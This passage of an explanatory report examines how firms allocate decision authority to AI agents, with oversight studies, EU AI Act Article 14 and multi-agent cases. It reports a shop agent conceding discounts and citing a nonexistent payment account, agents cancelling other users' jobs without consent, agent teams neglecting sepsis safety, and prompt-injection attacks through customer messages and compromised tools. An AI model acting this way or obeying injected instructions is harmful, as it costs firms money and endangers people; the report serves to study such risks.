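| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | €784 |
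| Anthropic's testers, after 50 requests | 5% | €2,667 |

Checking an invoice differs from checking code, so these limits show only how much the value of human approval depends on the reviewer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also points out that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks. An accountant whose name goes on the payment might check more carefully than a paid study participant.

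Better displays of an agent's work don't necessarily help people catch more of its errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people working with the agent got the wrong answer in ten of 12 attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The researchers later designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The studies were too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy.

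These results fit older research on automated advice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

A firm can't learn how good its reviewers are from how often they approve. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, but a perfect reviewer would do the same if 3% of the requests were wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the boiler maker adds 50 false invoices over a few months and the clerk stops 20, the clerk's true catch rate is probably between about 26% and 54%. The payment system must block the 30 that the clerk misses.

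### Approving less and interrupting more

People who use agents a lot tend to stop approving each step. Anthropic found in its February 2026 study that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and its next stop.)

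In Fama and Jensen's terms, these users moved from ratifying decisions to monitoring them, and kept the right to stop the agent. This may be a sensible use of their attention, since someone who isn't clicking through requests has more time to notice that the agent is solving the wrong problem. The shift could also be partly because people who dislike giving agents freedom use them less. The study counted interruptions but didn't show whether they came in time to prevent harm.

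*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing finished work can't reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise agents while they are working. That suits programming, where a task may last several minutes and a team can restore the old code, but it works badly for payments because an agent can send €18,000 in a second. The boiler maker could hold each large payment for two hours. That would give someone a chance to stop it, but would make *w* larger.

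People also seem to pay more attention to some questions than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a command. This may instead be because plans are wrong more often or leave more room for taste. Still, a product manager probably has more to contribute to one decision about what an agent should build than to 60 decisions about which files it may open. Answering fewer, larger questions is also less tiring for the reviewer.

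### Who decides when the agent writes the options?

Even an alert reviewer may have little influence. Suppose a batch of pumps turns out to be noisy, and an agent gives the boiler maker's service director three options: replace them all, replace them when customers complain, or offer a €50 discount. The agent recommends the second. The director reads the analysis carefully and agrees. But the agent left out a fourth option, which was to make the supplier pay for the replacements, because it couldn't open the folder containing the contract.

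In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the director kept formal authority, but the agent had most of the real authority. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that an AI system can gain such authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off. In the break-even rule, *d* is close to zero for an option the agent leaves out, because the director can't find it by checking the three options on the list. If an agent shortlists three of ten suppliers without knowing what matters most to the buyer, there is a 70% chance that the shortlist omits the buyer's best choice.

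The framing of the remaining options can have a similar effect. An agent can describe the same refund as "pay €90 now or risk losing a customer worth €1,200" or as "pay €90 that the contract doesn't require". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer often justified doing so by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Citibank's approvers had a related problem because the software's warning didn't show the amount about to leave the bank.

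The company that trains the model influences the options too. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after the training meant to make it safe and honest, using 20 business scenarios with two choices each. The trained version was much less likely to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so. In ranking tasks, the training also changed which groups, such as customers or shareholders, the model put first. A firm that rents a model can adjust its instructions but can't undo this training.

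Some of that rigidity is welcome, because a manager shouldn't be able to persuade an agent to hide a dangerous fault. It's more of a problem when two policies are both acceptable and the firm believes its director chose between them.

The service director could regain some influence by writing down two or three options before reading the agent's, and by asking which options it rejected and which records it couldn't open. This takes time, so it makes sense for the noisy pumps but not for a €90 refund. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends leaving a share of decisions entirely to people, so that they keep the skills they need to judge the agent's work.

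### What the calculation leaves out

The break-even rule works best for common errors of moderate size. For rare disasters, nobody knows *p*. If an agent has handled 10,000 cases without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000. If a disaster would lose €2 million and a reviewer catches 70% of errors, review is worth €420 per case at that rate. If the true rate is one in a million, which is also compatible with the agent's record, review is worth only €1.40. A firm that couldn't survive the loss should also pay more than the expected loss to avoid it.

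The rule also counts only the firm's losses. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the boiler maker keeps €90 and may never hear about the mistake. These mistakes could fall mostly on customers who write in a second language, and the average error rate would still look acceptable. When the quality team samples refusals, it should therefore include the agent's as well and calculate a separate error rate for each group of customers.

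Reviews also show how often the agent is wrong, so a firm should keep checking a few small payments even when the rule gives a result below break-even. Otherwise it won't know whether the agent still gets 3% of them wrong. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes continuously adjusting an AI system's influence as evidence of its reliability comes in. Under this approach, the firm combines the system's recommendation with one from a method it has already tested. If the tested method recommends ordering 300 pumps, the AI recommends 400, and the AI's current weight is a quarter, the firm orders 325.

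Dixon bases the weight mainly on evidence from outside the model rather than on the model's stated confidence. In simulations, this approach did better than fixed rules when the AI was good or improving, but a simpler rule that quickly fell back on the tested method did better when the AI was persistently poor. The idea suits quantities better than approvals, since a firm must either approve a suspect invoice or reject it.

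### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

For some systems, the law requires human oversight whatever the calculation shows. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

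- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

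Awareness of automation bias may not prevent it. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment knew the automatic checks were incomplete, but most still missed at least one hidden fault. A firm could meet this part of Article 14 with a training course and still have reviewers who catch very few errors.

The requirements don't apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

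*Annex I* includes the regulation on gas appliances, so the 2028 date matters to the boiler maker. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, AI in such a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. An AI system that shut down the burner when it detected overheating would probably meet both conditions. The refund agent wouldn't be high-risk on these grounds, because the Commission gives processing customers' claims as an example of a non-safety function. Other duties may still apply to it, including those under data protection law. DLA Piper, a law firm, describes that law's requirements for human oversight as converging with the AI Act's.

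## How do organisations set an agent's authority, and what happens when it crosses functions?

A firm needs an agent's error rate to use the break-even rule, but it has to give a new agent some authority before it knows that rate. Applying the rule to every decision also takes time, and a company can have many agents; One New Zealand (One NZ), a telecommunications company, had more than fifty in early 2026. Firms therefore also use rougher methods, which sort decisions or agents into a few classes and give each class a level of authority.

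### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sorts decisions by two features. Ambiguity is how far the data leave the answer open. Risk is how much damage a wrong answer does, including how hard it is to reverse. The examples come from One NZ:

| | Low risk | High risk |
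|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | *Routine:* automate it and have a person watch for patterns (choosing customers for a marketing campaign) | *Consequential:* let AI act within limits and have people handle exceptions (upgrading a customer's plan) |
| **High ambiguity** | *Exploratory:* people and AI experiment together (writing marketing content) | *Strategic:* people decide and AI supplies analysis (balancing demand and capacity in the network) |

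The briefing also divides a decision into framing, acting and learning. Acting covers most of what Fama and Jensen call initiation, ratification and implementation, and learning is close to what they call monitoring. Framing comes before all these steps because it sets the limits and defines a good result. People keep most of the framing even when an agent does all the acting.

One NZ's leaders set an absolute rule for its customer service agents that the company must never get a customer's price wrong. They use this rule to determine which decisions an agent may make alone and which need a person. They also try each new agent on a small group of customers before extending it to others. Agents now resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app.

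Nobody can promise to make no mistakes, so such a rule works best as a restriction on where the agent gets its prices. The boiler maker's system could copy every price from the official list and block any reply that contained a different one. This check would not catch errors about anything else, such as the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed.

Of the boiler maker's four decisions, the new heating screen fits the matrix best. It is exploratory, because nobody knows what customers will like and the team can restore the old screen. The others are harder to place:

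- **The refund.** Paying €90 for a missed appointment looks routine, but the briefing describes low-risk decisions as both minor and reversible, and the firm can rarely get a refund back. A goodwill refund is more ambiguous, which makes it exploratory. People are then supposed to correct mistakes before they matter, but they can't do that once the money has gone.
- **The supplier payment.** The €18,000 payment is consequential, so an agent may act within limits. That doesn't tell the finance director whether a person must approve it.
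- **The cut-off.** Changing the trip temperature is high-risk, but engineers could disagree about its ambiguity. If tests on a burner settle the answer, the decision is consequential and an agent could act on it. If they don't, it is strategic and people should decide.

The matrix also leaves out how often a decision arises, so small errors that add up still count as low-risk. A task can change class as the agent gets more freedom. One NZ's marketing teams first used agents to write content and are now developing agents that run whole campaigns. MIT CISR treats this as a move from exploratory to strategic.

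MIT CISR based the matrix on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and did not test whether companies that follow it get better results. Managers can use it to find out quickly that they disagree about a decision, but they will still need another way to settle the disagreement.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

A clerk may be perfectly able to pay invoices and still have no right to. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply the same distinction to agents at the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. They rate what an agent can do from C1 to C5, and separately rate what it may do:

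| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Perform a single task when someone calls it | Do the work, using the agent as a tool |
| A2 | Recommend | Decide and act |
| A3 | Act, if someone approves the action, can reverse it or has another safeguard | Supervise |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within set limits, including through irreversible actions | Set the goal and limits, and handle exceptions |
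| A5 | Run operations under a policy | Set the policy |

An agent's capability level limits its authority level, so a C3 agent can have at most A3 authority. The company then asks whether the risk at a given authority level is acceptable. If it isn't, even at A1, the company has to redesign the system.

ExxonMobil gave two of its systems less authority than their capability allowed. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole job (C4), but a person supervises it and approves important actions (A3), because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers use about 20,000 field reports a year. It could complete tasks itself (C3), but it may only give advice (A2). Staff can compare the first system's repairs with a correct record and undo them. The second system's advice on equipment is much harder to check, and choosing the wrong size can't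 be undone once the equipment is down a well.

Keeping the two ratings separate lets a manager reduce an agent's authority after an incident without first arguing about how capable it is. But the levels don't account for the amount of money involved. If the boiler maker's agent sends €50 refunds without approval, it takes irreversible actions, which suggests A4, though a low limit and regular sampling might count as safeguards under A3. An agent that pays €50,000 invoices could be given the same level, so the firm would still need an approval limit for each agent.

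The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's communications and media regulator, IMDA, similarly distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on the systems it can reach and whether it may change them or only read them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself what to do. An agent that can only read the boiler maker's ledger can't falsify an entry, however much autonomy it has in planning its work.

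IMDA's framework describes four degrees of human involvement. A person may approve every action, approve significant steps such as any payment, approve only critical steps such as payments above a set amount, or check the records afterwards. The framework recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, because reviewers who approve everything almost immediately are probably not reading the requests.

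The cyber-security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are more cautious. Their joint paper, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate and others, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Under that advice, the boiler maker shouldn't let an agent pay suppliers, even within limits. The agencies are concerned mainly about attackers, and an agent that rarely makes mistakes on genuine invoices may still obey a forged one. The agencies also suggest considering solutions that don't need an agent. For example, the boiler maker could write an ordinary program that pays €50 whenever the engineers' schedule shows a missed visit.

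*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, examines what happens when agents delegate to each other. It borrows the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them. Suppose the boiler maker's service director tells an agent to clear the backlog of complaints by Friday. The agent asks a second agent to close the oldest cases, and the second asks a third to tell the customers their cases are resolved. Each instruction is within the rules, so no agent questions it, even though nobody has answered the complaints.

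Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question a request that is permitted but doesn't make sense in context, or to ask a person to confirm it. The proposal is untested, and agents that ask too often would tire their reviewers, as repeated permission requests seem to have tired Anthropic's testers. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that monitoring adds to the cost of delegating to AI, so a person may be cheaper for high-consequence tasks.

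### Raising and withdrawing authority on the agent's record

A firm can start an agent at a low level of authority and adjust that level as results come in. Dixon's method does this by changing the weight given to an AI system's recommendation.

The boiler maker can't half-approve a refund, but it could use similar reasoning to adjust the agent's approval limit. Suppose the agent is either sound, with 0.5% of its refunds wrong, or faulty, with 3% wrong. The firm at first thinks these equally likely and lets the agent approve refunds of up to €50. Each month, a clerk who recognises every error checks 100 random refunds, and the firm follows three steps:

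1. Take the current odds that the agent is sound, which start at 1 to 1.
2. Multiply them by how much likelier the month's result would be from a sound agent than from a faulty one. With no errors, that is about 12.7 (0.995¹⁰⁰ ÷ 0.97¹⁰⁰). Each error divides it by about 6.2.
3. Convert the odds into a probability. Set the limit at €150 if it is at least 95% and €50 if it is between 50% and 95%. Below 50%, have a representative approve everything.

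Five months might go like this:

| Month | Errors found | Odds that the agent is sound | Probability | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12.7 to 1 | 93% | €50 |
| 2 | 0 | 162 to 1 | 99% | €150 |
| 3 | 2 | 55 to 1 | 98% | €150 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% | €50 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.16 to 1 | 14% | None |

If the developer replaced the model at the start of month 3, the rule reacted too slowly because it counted the old model's record towards the new one. If the firm had reset the odds to 1 to 1 when the model changed, the two errors in month 3 would have cut the probability to 25% and ended the agent's approvals two months earlier.

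A good record on small refunds is also weak evidence that the agent will handle large ones well, since those may involve harder cases. Before raising the limit, the boiler maker could have the agent recommend amounts for larger claims while representatives still decide them, then compare its recommendations with their decisions.

### One complaint and four functions

An agent could have a reasonable amount of authority in each of several functions and still have too much in total. Suppose a customer of the boiler maker writes that the house was cold for two days. After an update to the app, the burner kept restarting and the overheating cut-off tripped twice. The customer wants €120. The message leads to four decisions, which different people make:

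| Decision | Who makes it | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Refund the €120 | Service representative | Change the accounts |
| Record it in the ledger as the cost of a software fault | Accountant | Give refunds |
| Correct the app | Product team, with a second developer's approval | Decide that the fault has nothing to do with safety |
| Report the cut-off trips to the office outside the project | Safety engineer | Change the app |

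An agent with all four jobs could do everything in the last column. Finance would lose its segregation of duties, because the agent could both send money and write the accounting entry that explains the payment. The safety office would rely on information from the agent that had just changed the app.

This matters even if the agent is honest. It might read the message as an ordinary software complaint and overlook the cut-off trips. It would then pay the customer, record a software fault, stop the burner from restarting and send no safety report. The records would all agree because they came from a single reading of the message. If the accountant, developer and safety engineer had each read the message and had an independent 30% chance of noticing the trips, there would have been about a 66% chance that at least one of them did (1 − 0.7³).

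People have the opposite problem, in that facts get lost between departments. A busy representative might type "no heating" and never mention the cut-off. An agent that opened a case in all four functions within a minute would be an improvement. The boiler maker can keep that benefit by letting one agent propose all four actions while each function keeps its own approver. The agent should forward the customer's own words along with its summary. The boiler could also report every cut-off trip directly to the safety office, so that the warning doesn't depend on the agent.

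Combining functions in one agent also exposes more of the firm to attack. A customer's message can contain hidden instructions for the agent, a technique called prompt injection. If the agent that reads complaints can also change the app's code, anyone who can send a complaint could try to use the agent to alter that code.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the danger with two hypothetical attacks. In one, an attacker breaks into a scheduling tool attached to a customer support agent and uses it to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. In the other, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and never reviews the permissions. An attacker who takes over a minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments. These actions look like a trusted agent's normal work in the log, so nobody notices for some time.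 Giving each agent access only to what its task requires, and checking its permission at every request, would limit both attacks. IMDA notes that this is easier with several specialised agents than with one that has many tools.

### A shop with one agent, then a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small real business in which one agent did several jobs. In the first phase, a version of Claude called Claudius ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees.

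Claudius, the Claude agent running the shop, could change prices while talking to customers, which the staff who deal with customers in many shops can't do. Employees persuaded it to issue many discount codes, and it gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without checking costs. For a while, it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The shop lost money. Anthropic blamed a lack of suitable tools and thought that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests.

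In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, which set targets and had to approve financial decisions. Claudius then gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of the item. A firm that counted only discounts would have missed this and thought the manager a success.

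The shop became more profitable, but Anthropic suspects that this happened in spite of the manager. The two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. When an employee proposed fixing the price of onions months in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Anthropic thinks that procedures helped more. Claudius had to research the price and delivery time of a new product before replying, and its stock list now showed what it had paid for each item. A third agent, which made T-shirts and other branded goods, also did well, partly because its job was clearly separate. Claudius couldn't pay suppliers itself, so it needed a person for every purchase. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, so the results can't show how much each change contributed. But they suggest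 that a firm should try giving an agent better information and a fixed procedure before adding a second agent to supervise it.

### One shared agent or one for each user?

When several people need the same resource, a firm can give each of them an agent or have one agent serve them all. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared the two in 77 scenarios, none of which allowed everyone to get what they wanted. The shared agent generally did better. With Claude Opus 5, the results were:

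| What the users shared | Measure | One shared agent | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for releasing code | Value of released changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked lodging together, and one person made a special request. The shared agent met the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

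The separate agents' lack of information, which Jensen and Meckling's theory would lead us to suspect, explains only part of the gap. At the clinic, some patients' details arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's separate agents failed one of these patients, at least one agent had all the facts about the urgency. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

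Other agents, running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen, did too much, cancelling or cutting back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually had better group results, but users whose jobs were cancelled might not consider this good coordination.

The separate agents improved a lot with the right instructions. At the clinic, Opus 5's success rate rose to 95%, above the shared agent's, when the agents were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on what they heard from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. For the computing budget, an extra agent that directed the others helped. For group orders, letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference, but blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages did help. With that block, 73% of the Opus 5 orders that had previously failed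 succeeded, compared with 46% when Paliskara and colleagues just reran them.

These results support using one shared agent for jobs like the boiler maker's repair calendar, where every district wants the same engineers. The experiment tested how well agents shared scarce resources, not whether they caught false invoices or unsafe designs, so it doesn't support having one agent handle the whole complaint.

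### When every agent leaves safety to another

The boiler maker could separate these duties again by giving the refund, ledger entry, software fix and safety report to four different agents. But each agent might then treat the cut-off trips as another agent's responsibility.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found this kind of behaviour when they compared single agents with teams of nine (a manager and eight programmers). One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

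With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The test included 28 patients with sepsis, so the team's program missed about 16 more of them. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but about one point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A firm therefore can't assume that a model that behaves well alone, or in one kind of team, will behave well in a different kind of team.

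Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When an agent in a team did see the problem, it often left it alone because the fault was outside its part of the work. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to about four points when comparing runs that matched on whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to correct it. This is good evidence for the explanation in the sepsis task, although an AI model classified the agents' behaviour. Diffusion of responsibility accounted for less of the gap in the news task.

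The agents still did worse when they reviewed each other's work, when they talked in a group chat, and when every programmer was told that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and name one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file. Naming a lead made the team more likely to test the program and correct it, while the written requirements seemed to make each agent more cautious in its own part.

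In the sepsis task, someone first had to look for the danger, and nobody had that job until the manager assigned it. The safety lead was still part of the team, unlike the independent authority that the Columbia board wanted. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, Srinivasan and colleagues tried an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation. With Claude Opus 4.1, this change alone raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's.

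All the agents ran on Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently. The comparison also uses the single agent's balance between patients and cost as the correct standard, and a hospital with a fixed budget might disagree. For the boiler maker, the simplest precaution is to have one agent check whether each complaint involves safety, and let it send a case to the safety office without the other agents' agreement.

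### Who owns an agent?

One NZ deploys no agent without a named business owner, who monitors its results and is accountable for them. According to MIT CISR, One NZ's business units decide what each agent is for, and a central team owns the data, technical design and delivery. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles accounts. A finance specialist in the central team built it and managed it day to day, which reduced the time finance and the central team spent coordinating.

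Jensen and Meckling's trade-off applies to ownership too. The boiler maker's head of customer service can tell when a refund is unfair, which a central AI team may miss. But the central team can see every agent's permissions and correct a shared fault once for everyone. The firm could therefore let the head of service define a good refund and judge the results, while the central team grants access, keeps the logs and can switch the agent off. Raising the refund limit should need approval from both, because the head of service benefits from faster refunds and the central team benefits from wider use of its agents.

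One NZ's reconciliation agent shows a risk of local ownership. If a chief financial officer owns the agent that checks the finance department's own payments, someone else, such as internal audit, should test the agent and review changes to it.

It's harder to find an owner for an agent that works across functions. No department head at the boiler maker knows enough to judge a refund, a ledger entry, a software fix and a safety report. The firm could name its chief operating officer, but they would probably have to rely on the agent's account of its work, and so would have formal authority but little real authority. It would do better to give each function's agent its own owner and make another person responsible for handovers between the agents, with the power to stop any of them.

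The boiler maker can arrange this because it controls all the agents involved, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls "singular governance". If the pump supplier's agent starts sending invoices directly to the boiler maker's agent, the boiler maker can refuse them, but it can't inspect the supplier's agent, change its instructions or switch it off.
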